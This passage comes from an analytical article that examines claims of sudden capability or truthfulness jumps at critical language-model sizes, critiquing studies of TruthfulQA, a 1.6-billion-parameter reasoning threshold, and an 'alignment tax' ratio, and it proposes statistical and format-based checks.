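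When every error followed one consistent rule, the correct solution's share stayed between 43% and 49% at all four sizes. The incorrect solutions were slightly shorter, and among solutions of equal length the share was even closer to 50%. A widely repeated misconception resembles a consistent rule more than a random error, so these results fit the finding that scale alone did not help early models on TruthfulQA. One experiment also suggests a way that learning more can hurt. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 5 points above 50% when the choice of error was unpredictable, and 7 points below 50% when the models could learn which error to expect.

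These models were trained on mathematical text without instruction tuning, so the percentages don't carry over to TruthfulQA. The effect of splitting probability does carry over, but it can raise or lower TruthfulQA scores, because true answers also have many wordings. MC1 includes only one of those wordings, so a model that spreads its probability over several of them can give the listed one less probability than a misconception that people nearly always phrase the same way.

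### Knowing, choosing and saying the truth

A model may have information about which answer is true, pick that answer from a list, and still say something false when asked directly. Looking inside the model can help show whether it has the information. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on a range of multiple-choice tests. They appended each option to the question and recorded how active each of the model's components was. Most components carried no useful signal, but a few were consistently most active, or least active, on the correct option.

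On a test of physical common sense, the activity of the best such component usually distinguished the correct option from the wrong one within a question, but its level varied so much between questions that no single cutoff could separate true statements from false ones. Such a signal would help a model choose from a list more than judge a single statement. The signals may also reflect how plausible an answer sounds, and Liu and colleagues found no clear link between these components and words about truth.

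Choosing an answer is usually easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues compared the two on difficult mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model scored much higher on the multiple-choice version than on written answers, and the multiple-choice grades for individual problems agreed only weakly with those from a program that checked the written solutions (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit for choosing an answer that it had failed to produce on its own. A model's score on MC1 or the two-option version may therefore jump without a similar change in what it tells users.

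Scores on tests of ordinary facts often rise more steadily than TruthfulQA scores. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, written answers to trivia questions improved from the start of training, long before MMLU scores rose above chance. This fits the 2021 results, in which larger models scored higher on edited TruthfulQA questions but lower on the originals.

Newer tests don't always show such a clear trend. Namjoo and colleagues used a language model to generate 131 factual questions on neutral subjects, each with a true and a false answer, and checked the answers themselves. They then used classifiers trained on TruthfulQA to predict the true answer from the internal states of Qwen2.5 models. The classifiers scored 67.9%, 61.1% and 66.4% for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For another 131 questions about misconceptions, they told the language model to write false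 answers with the negations and hedges typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. On these, the classifiers scored 47.3%, 58.8% and 58.8%. With so few questions, most of the differences between sizes could be due to chance, but the drop from 67.9% to 47.3% at the smallest size suggests that its classifier had relied heavily on style.

Style can also reveal the answers on newer tests. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. If models began to use length as a cue at some size, they would appear to become much better at recognising falsehoods.

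## Testing two recent claims of a critical model size

A tester can look for the cause of a jump by changing one part of the test and checking whether the jump remains. The table shows what should happen to a jump between two neighbouring model sizes if each explanation is right.

| Change | Capability: the larger model knows or reasons more | Compliance: it answers in the required form | Measurement: scoring rule or luck |
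|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if it was luck |
| Paired comparison | Well above the error | Well above the error | Within the error if it was luck |
| Only valid answers counted | Stays | Shrinks if replies were unreadable | Stays |
| Options reordered | Stays | Smaller model keeps picking the same letter | May shrink if it was luck |
| Cloze in place of letters | Stays | Shrinks if letter binding was the cause | May stay |
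| Continuous score | Stays | Usually stays | Becomes gradual if the scoring rule was the cause |
| Equal practice | Stays, unless practice teaches the ability | Shrinks or moves to smaller models | Little change |
| Extra sizes or training runs | Same place in most runs | Same place in most runs | Spreads out or moves |
| Fresh test of the same knowledge | Stays | Stays only if the format is the same | Disappears if it was luck |

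The tests that need the least compute reuse answers the tester has already saved. The tester can compare the models question by question, leave out unreadable replies and, if the files contain probabilities, calculate a continuous score. Running the same models again with reordered options, in the cloze format or on new questions takes more compute, as does running any intermediate sizes the developer has released. Giving the models equal practice takes far more, because every model needs fine-tuning. Training new sizes, or the same size with new seeds, takes the most by far.

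Some results are still ambiguous. A jump that persists under a continuous score may come from letter binding. If a jump shrinks in the cloze format, the tester needs to check which model's score changed, because the format can understate the larger model's knowledge as well as reveal the smaller model's. Giving the models equal practice may reveal an ability they already had or teach them a new one. Leaving out unreadable replies inflates the score of a model that gives readable answers only to easy questions. A jump that appears at different points in different training runs may still be sudden in each run.

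*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the OLMo 2 models, follows OLMES in using the better of each base model's letter and cloze scores. That is fair for ranking models, but developers should publish both scores to help diagnose a jump, because the better score alone doesn't show the model size at which letter scores overtake cloze scores.

A statistically significant jump in score is not enough to show that a larger model has gained an ability. On WSC, a small test of what a pronoun refers to, *Pythia* (2023) lists scores of 36.5% at 70 and 160 million parameters, 62.5% at 410 million and 36.5% at 1 billion. The rise is nearly four standard errors, and without the 1-billion-parameter model it would look like an emerging ability. But the three identical scores suggest that those models always gave the same one of two possible answers. A model that always gave the other answer would score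 63.5%, close to the 62.5% at 410 million.

### A reasoning threshold near 1.6 billion parameters

Researchers often report critical sizes, which vary widely. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) finds a transition at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on questions about mobile networks. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), which tests models on isolating faulty web servers, reports a transition near 3 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token). It describes the boundary as approximate because one model with 2 billion did well and another with 3 billion did not. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a threshold of about 50 billion from models with 8 to 13 billion active parameters, and notes that confirming it would require testing models of 30 to 70 billion.

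In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) place a threshold for reasoning at about 1.6 billion parameters. They tested 23 openly released models with 117 million to 9.2 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM, TinyLlama, StableLM2 and Gemma 2 families. Thirteen are base models and ten are instruction-tuned.

One of the tests was CommonsenseQA, with 1,221 questions and five options each. The prompt gave seven solved examples with the reasoning written out. The model had to write its own reasoning and finish with "So the answer is" and a letter in brackets. A program looked for that letter and gave no credit to a reply without one.

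The smallest GPT-2 scored 4.2%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest Gemma 2 scored 75.9%. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from two models in between. GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 19.6%, and StableLM2, with 1.64 billion, scored 43.0%.

The 23-point gap is about 13 standard errors, too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. Unreadable replies cannot explain it either, because the gap is wider when only readable replies are counted. Hsiao and Dutta regard unreadable replies as a weakness of models below the threshold, but StableLM2 is one of the four models with more than 200 of them, so it was right in at least 51% of its readable replies. GPT-2 XL had 200 or fewer unreadable replies, so it was right in at most about 23% of its readable ones.

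The comparison is weak because it doesn't isolate the effect of size. StableLM2 is only 7% larger than GPT-2 XL, but it came out five years later. GPT-2's developers trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web links, while StableLM2's used a much broader mixture of web pages, books, code and mathematics. Those differences are far more likely to have caused the 23-point gap than 100 million extra parameters.

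Separating the effect of size from that of model family requires families with models on both sides of 1.6 billion parameters. Only SmolLM2 and OpenELM have them, and Hsiao and Dutta name OpenELM as an exception to the threshold. SmolLM2 has no model between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so its rise could come anywhere in that range. The rise may also depend on the amount of training, as SmolLM2's letter scores on MMLU did.

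The answer format could also contribute to the gap between GPT-2 XL and StableLM2, because every answer had to be a letter. Gu and colleagues have already tested StableLM2 and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on the same 1,221 questions in both this format and cloze, which scores the text of each answer instead. Adding GPT-2 XL and the SmolLM2 models to that comparison would take little computing time. If GPT-2 XL came close to StableLM2 with cloze, the gap would probably be due to letter binding, the ability to match an answer to its letter.

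Hsiao and Dutta set the repetition penalty to 0.0001 to prevent empty replies. In the Hugging Face software they used, a value of 1 is neutral, and a value this low strongly favours tokens already in the prompt or the reply. The effect may differ between models, so the test should be rerun with the neutral setting before anyone tries to explain the gap.

### Proofs about invented creatures

Hsiao and Dutta's other test, PrOntoQA-OOD, uses made-up words, which are meant to remove the advantage of knowledge. For example, the model must prove that Alex is not floral from "Every impus is not floral" and "Alex is an impus". The test had 100 questions for each of six rules of deduction, and a program compared each written proof with a correct one.

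Every model scored above 95% on the three easiest rules, but Hsiao and Dutta report gaps on two harder ones, proof by cases and proof by contradiction. In a proof by cases, the model shows that a conclusion follows from each of two possibilities. In a proof by contradiction, it assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives something false. Their results for much smaller models, given as baselines for a fine-tuning experiment, don't fit a size threshold.

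| Rule | Just below the reported gap | Just above it | Much smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by cases | GPT-2 large, 762 million: 0% | OpenELM-Instruct, 1.1 billion: 53% | OpenELM, 270 million: 41%; SmolLM2, 135 million: 19% |
| Proof by contradiction | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion: 0% | StableLM2, tuned, 1.6 billion: 22% | OpenELM-Instruct, 270 million: 11%; OpenELM, 270 million: 3% |

On proof by cases, an OpenELM model with 270 million parameters did far better than a GPT-2 nearly three times its size. The smaller OpenELM scored 12 points below the 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM, a difference of only 1.7 standard errors. Scores therefore differ much more clearly between GPT-2 and newer models than between small and large models.

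GPT-2 also had a harder version of the task. Its prompt is limited to 1,024 tokens, so Hsiao and Dutta gave it three solved examples, while the other models got eight. For proof by contradiction, they also compared a base GPT-2 with an instruction-tuned StableLM2. Model family, training data, tuning and prompt therefore all change along with size at the supposed threshold.

The length of the proofs could exaggerate any difference between models. A proof by contradiction in this test has 13 sentences, while the easiest proofs have two or three. If a proof counts only when every sentence is right and errors are independent, a model that gets 70% of sentences right completes 1% of the long proofs. One that gets 89% right completes 22%, the score of the tuned StableLM2. Scoring the saved proofs sentence by sentence would test this with almost no extra work.

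Fine-tuning results also weaken the case for a fixed minimum size. Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned the six smallest models on 1,620 solved examples covering all six rules and used another 180 to choose the best version. On proof by contradiction, the 270-million-parameter OpenELM rose from 3% to 46%, and the instruction-tuned 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 from 3% to 42%. But results on the hard rules were erratic. On proof by cases, the same OpenELM model improved from 41% to 66%, while its instruction-tuned version fell from 30% to 4%. The larger models did not get this training, so the comparison with them is unequal.

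Hsiao and Dutta also compared attention in the smallest GPT-2 and the largest Gemma 2 on a single proof. The larger model gave more weight to the word that should come next. Because the two models differ so much in size and come from different families, this comparison cannot show what changes near 1.6 billion parameters.

Hsiao and Dutta ran some of the tests in the first table: they counted unreadable replies, used a second kind of task and gave some models practice. They did not reorder options, use cloze or a continuous score, give every model the same practice, or repeat training runs. To confirm their claim, researchers would need several model families with closely spaced sizes between about 1 and 2 billion parameters, with all models in a family trained on the same data. Most families would have to improve sharply near 1.6 billion, and the improvement would still have to appear when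 the format changed and when every model had the same practice.

The study includes instruction-tuned models but does not show that they share a threshold with base models. Hsiao and Dutta did not estimate separate thresholds for the two kinds of model, although eight of their base models have a tuned counterpart. For the smallest OpenELM, tuning lowers the figure from 41% to 30% on one of the two hard rules and raises it from 3% to 11% on the other.

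### Truthfulness scores that fall and then rise

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a claim about two scores at once. In 63 base models from 16 families, scores for reasoning and truthfulness are said to move in opposite directions below a critical size and together above it. HellaSwag stands for reasoning and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. Between each model and the next larger one in its family, Amin calculates

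γ = (change in TruthfulQA score) / (change in HellaSwag score).

A ratio below −0.1 puts the models in what Amin calls the "alignment tax" phase, and a ratio above 0.1 puts them in the "alignment bonus" phase. The critical size is where the ratio crosses zero. In Amin (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature*, a plain-language account, the same author stresses that this is not one number. These are the estimates for eight of the families:

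| Family | Models | Critical size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 (95% interval 2.9 to 13.4) |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | None found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | None found |

HellaSwag scores almost always rise with model size, so the sign of the ratio usually depends only on whether TruthfulQA scores rise or fall. The claim is then essentially that TruthfulQA scores follow a U-shaped curve, which Amin acknowledges others had already found. The new part is the attempt to measure, explain and predict where the curve turns.

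The correlation with TruthfulQA also changes sign for tests other than HellaSwag. *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling* (Amin, 2026), an online dashboard, compares five tests in pairs. The correlation changes from negative to positive in all four pairs that include TruthfulQA and in none of the other six. Leaving out one model family at a time hardly affected the signs. This is decent evidence that TruthfulQA behaves differently from the other tests in several families, but it does not show that reasoning and truthfulness compete inside a model, since any score that falls with size will correlate negatively with any score that rises with size.

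Amin used the MC1 version of TruthfulQA throughout. That was a good choice, because MC2 can fall and rise as a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. MC1 in its original form also doesn't label the answers with letters, so letter binding should not affect it. But MC1 has only 817 questions, and the changes between neighbouring sizes are often small.

### Why the ratio is unstable

Dividing by a small change magnifies errors. Suppose the TruthfulQA score falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is typical for two similar models on 817 questions. If the HellaSwag score rises by 20 points, the ratio is −0.05 with a standard error of about 0.08. If it rises by only 2 points, the ratio is −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.75, and the true ratio could be positive or negative. Errors in the HellaSwag scores add to the uncertainty.

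A very large ratio can appear for the same reason. Amin's dashboard also applies the method to recent commercial models. Two Claude models differ by 1.2 points on a coding test and 17.2 on a science test, which gives a ratio of 14.3. The ratio is this large mostly because the coding score changed so little.

Amin presents OLMo as independent confirmation because TruthfulQA was 31.1% at both 1 and 7 billion parameters while HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points, so the ratio of the TruthfulQA change to the HellaSwag change is exactly zero. But by Wang's rule of thumb for paired scores, the ratio's 95% range is about −0.23 to 0.23, which covers the whole transition phase and part of the phases on either side. Amin also used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the formula for the boundary, so OLMo cannot confirm it. The better evidence comes from OPT, BLOOM and Cerebras, where the formula gave the correct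 sign for 15 of 18 steps between neighbouring sizes.

It would be safer to report the fall below the critical size and the rise above it separately, each with its error. A paired test on TruthfulQA can then show whether each change is real.

### The Pythia estimate

Pythia is Amin's best-documented model family, but the evidence for a turn at 3.5 billion parameters is weak. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of −0.989 across all eight Pythia sizes, which go up to 12 billion parameters and include two above the supposed critical size. If the scores rose together after 3.5 billion, this negative correlation should be weaker. The plain-language account also describes TruthfulQA scores as falling across the Pythia sizes.

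Earlier measurements also show no sign that the effect of scale reverses at 3.5 billion parameters. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the same eight models at eight points in training, from 4 to 300 billion tokens. Scores on both MC1 and MC2 fell with more parameters and with more training tokens, and larger models' scores fell more during training. The analysis fitted straight-line trends, so it could have missed a small upturn in the largest models.

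The position of the crossing also depends on the curve. Amin's dashboard gives a straight line for the ratio,

γ = 0.629 · log₁₀(N) − 5.886,

where *N* is the number of parameters. This crosses zero at 2.3 billion, just below the published interval. The dashboard also gives an S-shaped curve with a critical size of 3.9 billion, but that is the curve's midpoint, where the ratio is still −1.5. The curve crosses zero at about 10.6 billion. Since the interval extends beyond the largest Pythia model, the data don't exclude a crossing outside the family altogether. The paper calls the transition sharp, whereas the dashboard lists it as a crossover.

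The lowest and highest critical sizes across families have a similar problem. OPT's value of 0.12 billion parameters is the size of its smallest model, so there is no smaller one in which the scores could diverge. Falcon's value of 7 billion comes from three models, which give only two ratios.

### Width and measurements inside the models

Amin's explanation is that narrow models lack room at their output to express reasoning and truthfulness together. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. When Amin divided both scores by width, the correlation between them changed from negative to positive in all five families tested. In Pythia, for example, it went from −0.989 to +0.963.

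The paper includes a caveat that dividing bounded scores by a shared, growing number can itself create a positive correlation. For example, three models that score 30, 40 and 50 on HellaSwag and 25, 24 and 23 on TruthfulQA show a perfect negative correlation between the two tests. If each model is twice as wide as the one before, dividing by relative width gives 30, 20 and 12.5 on HellaSwag and 25, 12 and 5.75 on TruthfulQA, and the correlation becomes +0.99. The reversal is therefore almost no evidence for the explanation.

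The internal measurements don't have that flaw. Amin ran 16 prompts about reasoning and 16 about truthfulness through 40 models from nine families, and compared the models' internal states on the two sets. In 38 models, no attention head represented reasoning and truthfulness in opposing directions. However, Amin used a strict definition, which counted a head as opposing only if the similarity was below −0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1) for more than half of the prompt pairs.

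In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the similarity between the two kinds of prompt fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer. In the models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, it rose at that layer. A wider output layer raised the 1-billion-parameter model's similarity to 0.805. This result is the most direct support for a bottleneck, because the test changed the suspected part of the model and kept the prompts the same.

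But 1 billion parameters is well below the interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion for Pythia's critical size. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model also has only 16 layers, while the smaller 410-million-parameter model has 24. Amin cites a near-zero ratio in the 16-layer OLMo as evidence that the number of layers is not responsible. This is reasonable, but the ratio is imprecise. A stronger test would check whether the wider output layer also improves TruthfulQA scores.

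Amin then added a "truth direction" to the internal state of three Pythia models as they generated text. This changed the output on 60% of prompts at 410 million parameters, 30% at 1 billion and 20% at 2.8 billion. A changed output is not necessarily correct, although the paper describes the 60% as corrected outputs. For example, given the start of an argument that penguins can fly because all birds can, the altered model wrote that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins, which does not address whether they can fly.

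### The prediction for Llama-2

Accurate predictions for models left out of a fit are usually better evidence than a good fit. Using 40 Pythia scores, Amin fitted equations in which the change in each of five scores depends on the current values of all five. The equations predicted Llama-2's scores with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best simple polynomial curve. This is a success, especially since equations with 20 to 30 coefficients fitted to so few scores could easily have predicted another model family's scores badly.

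The Llama-2 prediction is a weaker test of the critical size because all three models have at least 7 billion parameters, which puts them on one side of the claimed transition for standard models. An average error in score levels also doesn't show whether the equations predicted the direction of a small change. In one place, the paper describes the TruthfulQA fit as using Llama-1, Llama-2's direct predecessor, which would make the prediction easier.

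### What could confirm or refute the claim

Amin compared many families and sizes, used a test without answer letters, left out each family in turn, and predicted one family's scores from another's. The paper doesn't report a paired comparison of TruthfulQA answers, a continuous score, a comparison of models given equal practice, repeated training runs, or new questions about other misconceptions. The Pythia models are already public, so anyone could run the paired comparison and the new questions with little compute.

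The paper lists four findings that would weaken the claim, some more useful as tests than others. One is an error above 15% on a new family, but the straight-line baseline on the dashboard would also pass this test, with an error of 14.6%. Another is a family in which dividing by width fails to reduce the negative correlation, but the arithmetic makes that outcome unlikely. A model at the critical size with many competing attention heads would also count against the claim, provided the heads meet the strict definition of competition.

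The most useful criterion is whether a family of at least five models, spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, shows no change of sign. Pythia may meet it if a paired test finds no rise in TruthfulQA scores among its largest models. Qwen3 shows no change of sign, but Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data that moved the critical size below the smallest model. That may be true, but testing it requires a prediction made before the scores are known. Otherwise, any family without a change of sign can be said to have changed at a size smaller than those tested.

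To confirm a critical size, researchers would need a model family with closely spaced sizes. TruthfulQA scores would have to fall significantly as models grow toward a size named in advance, then rise significantly as they grow past it. This reversal should recur in most training runs and on new questions. To support width as the explanation, researchers would also need to train models with the same parameter count and data but different widths, and find that the reversal comes earlier in the wider ones.

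The 63 models are base models, so these results don't show where instruction-tuned models would turn, or whether they would turn at all. Amin reports a correlation of +0.72 between a coding test and a science test for 34 recent models from ten developers, but those are different tests, and a correlation across developers doesn't measure the change between two sizes in one family. In one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, later training raised the internal similarity from 0.871 to 0.952, so tuning can affect the quantity Amin measures. Running the base and tuned versions of several families on the same TruthfulQA questions would show whether tuning also moves or removes the turn.
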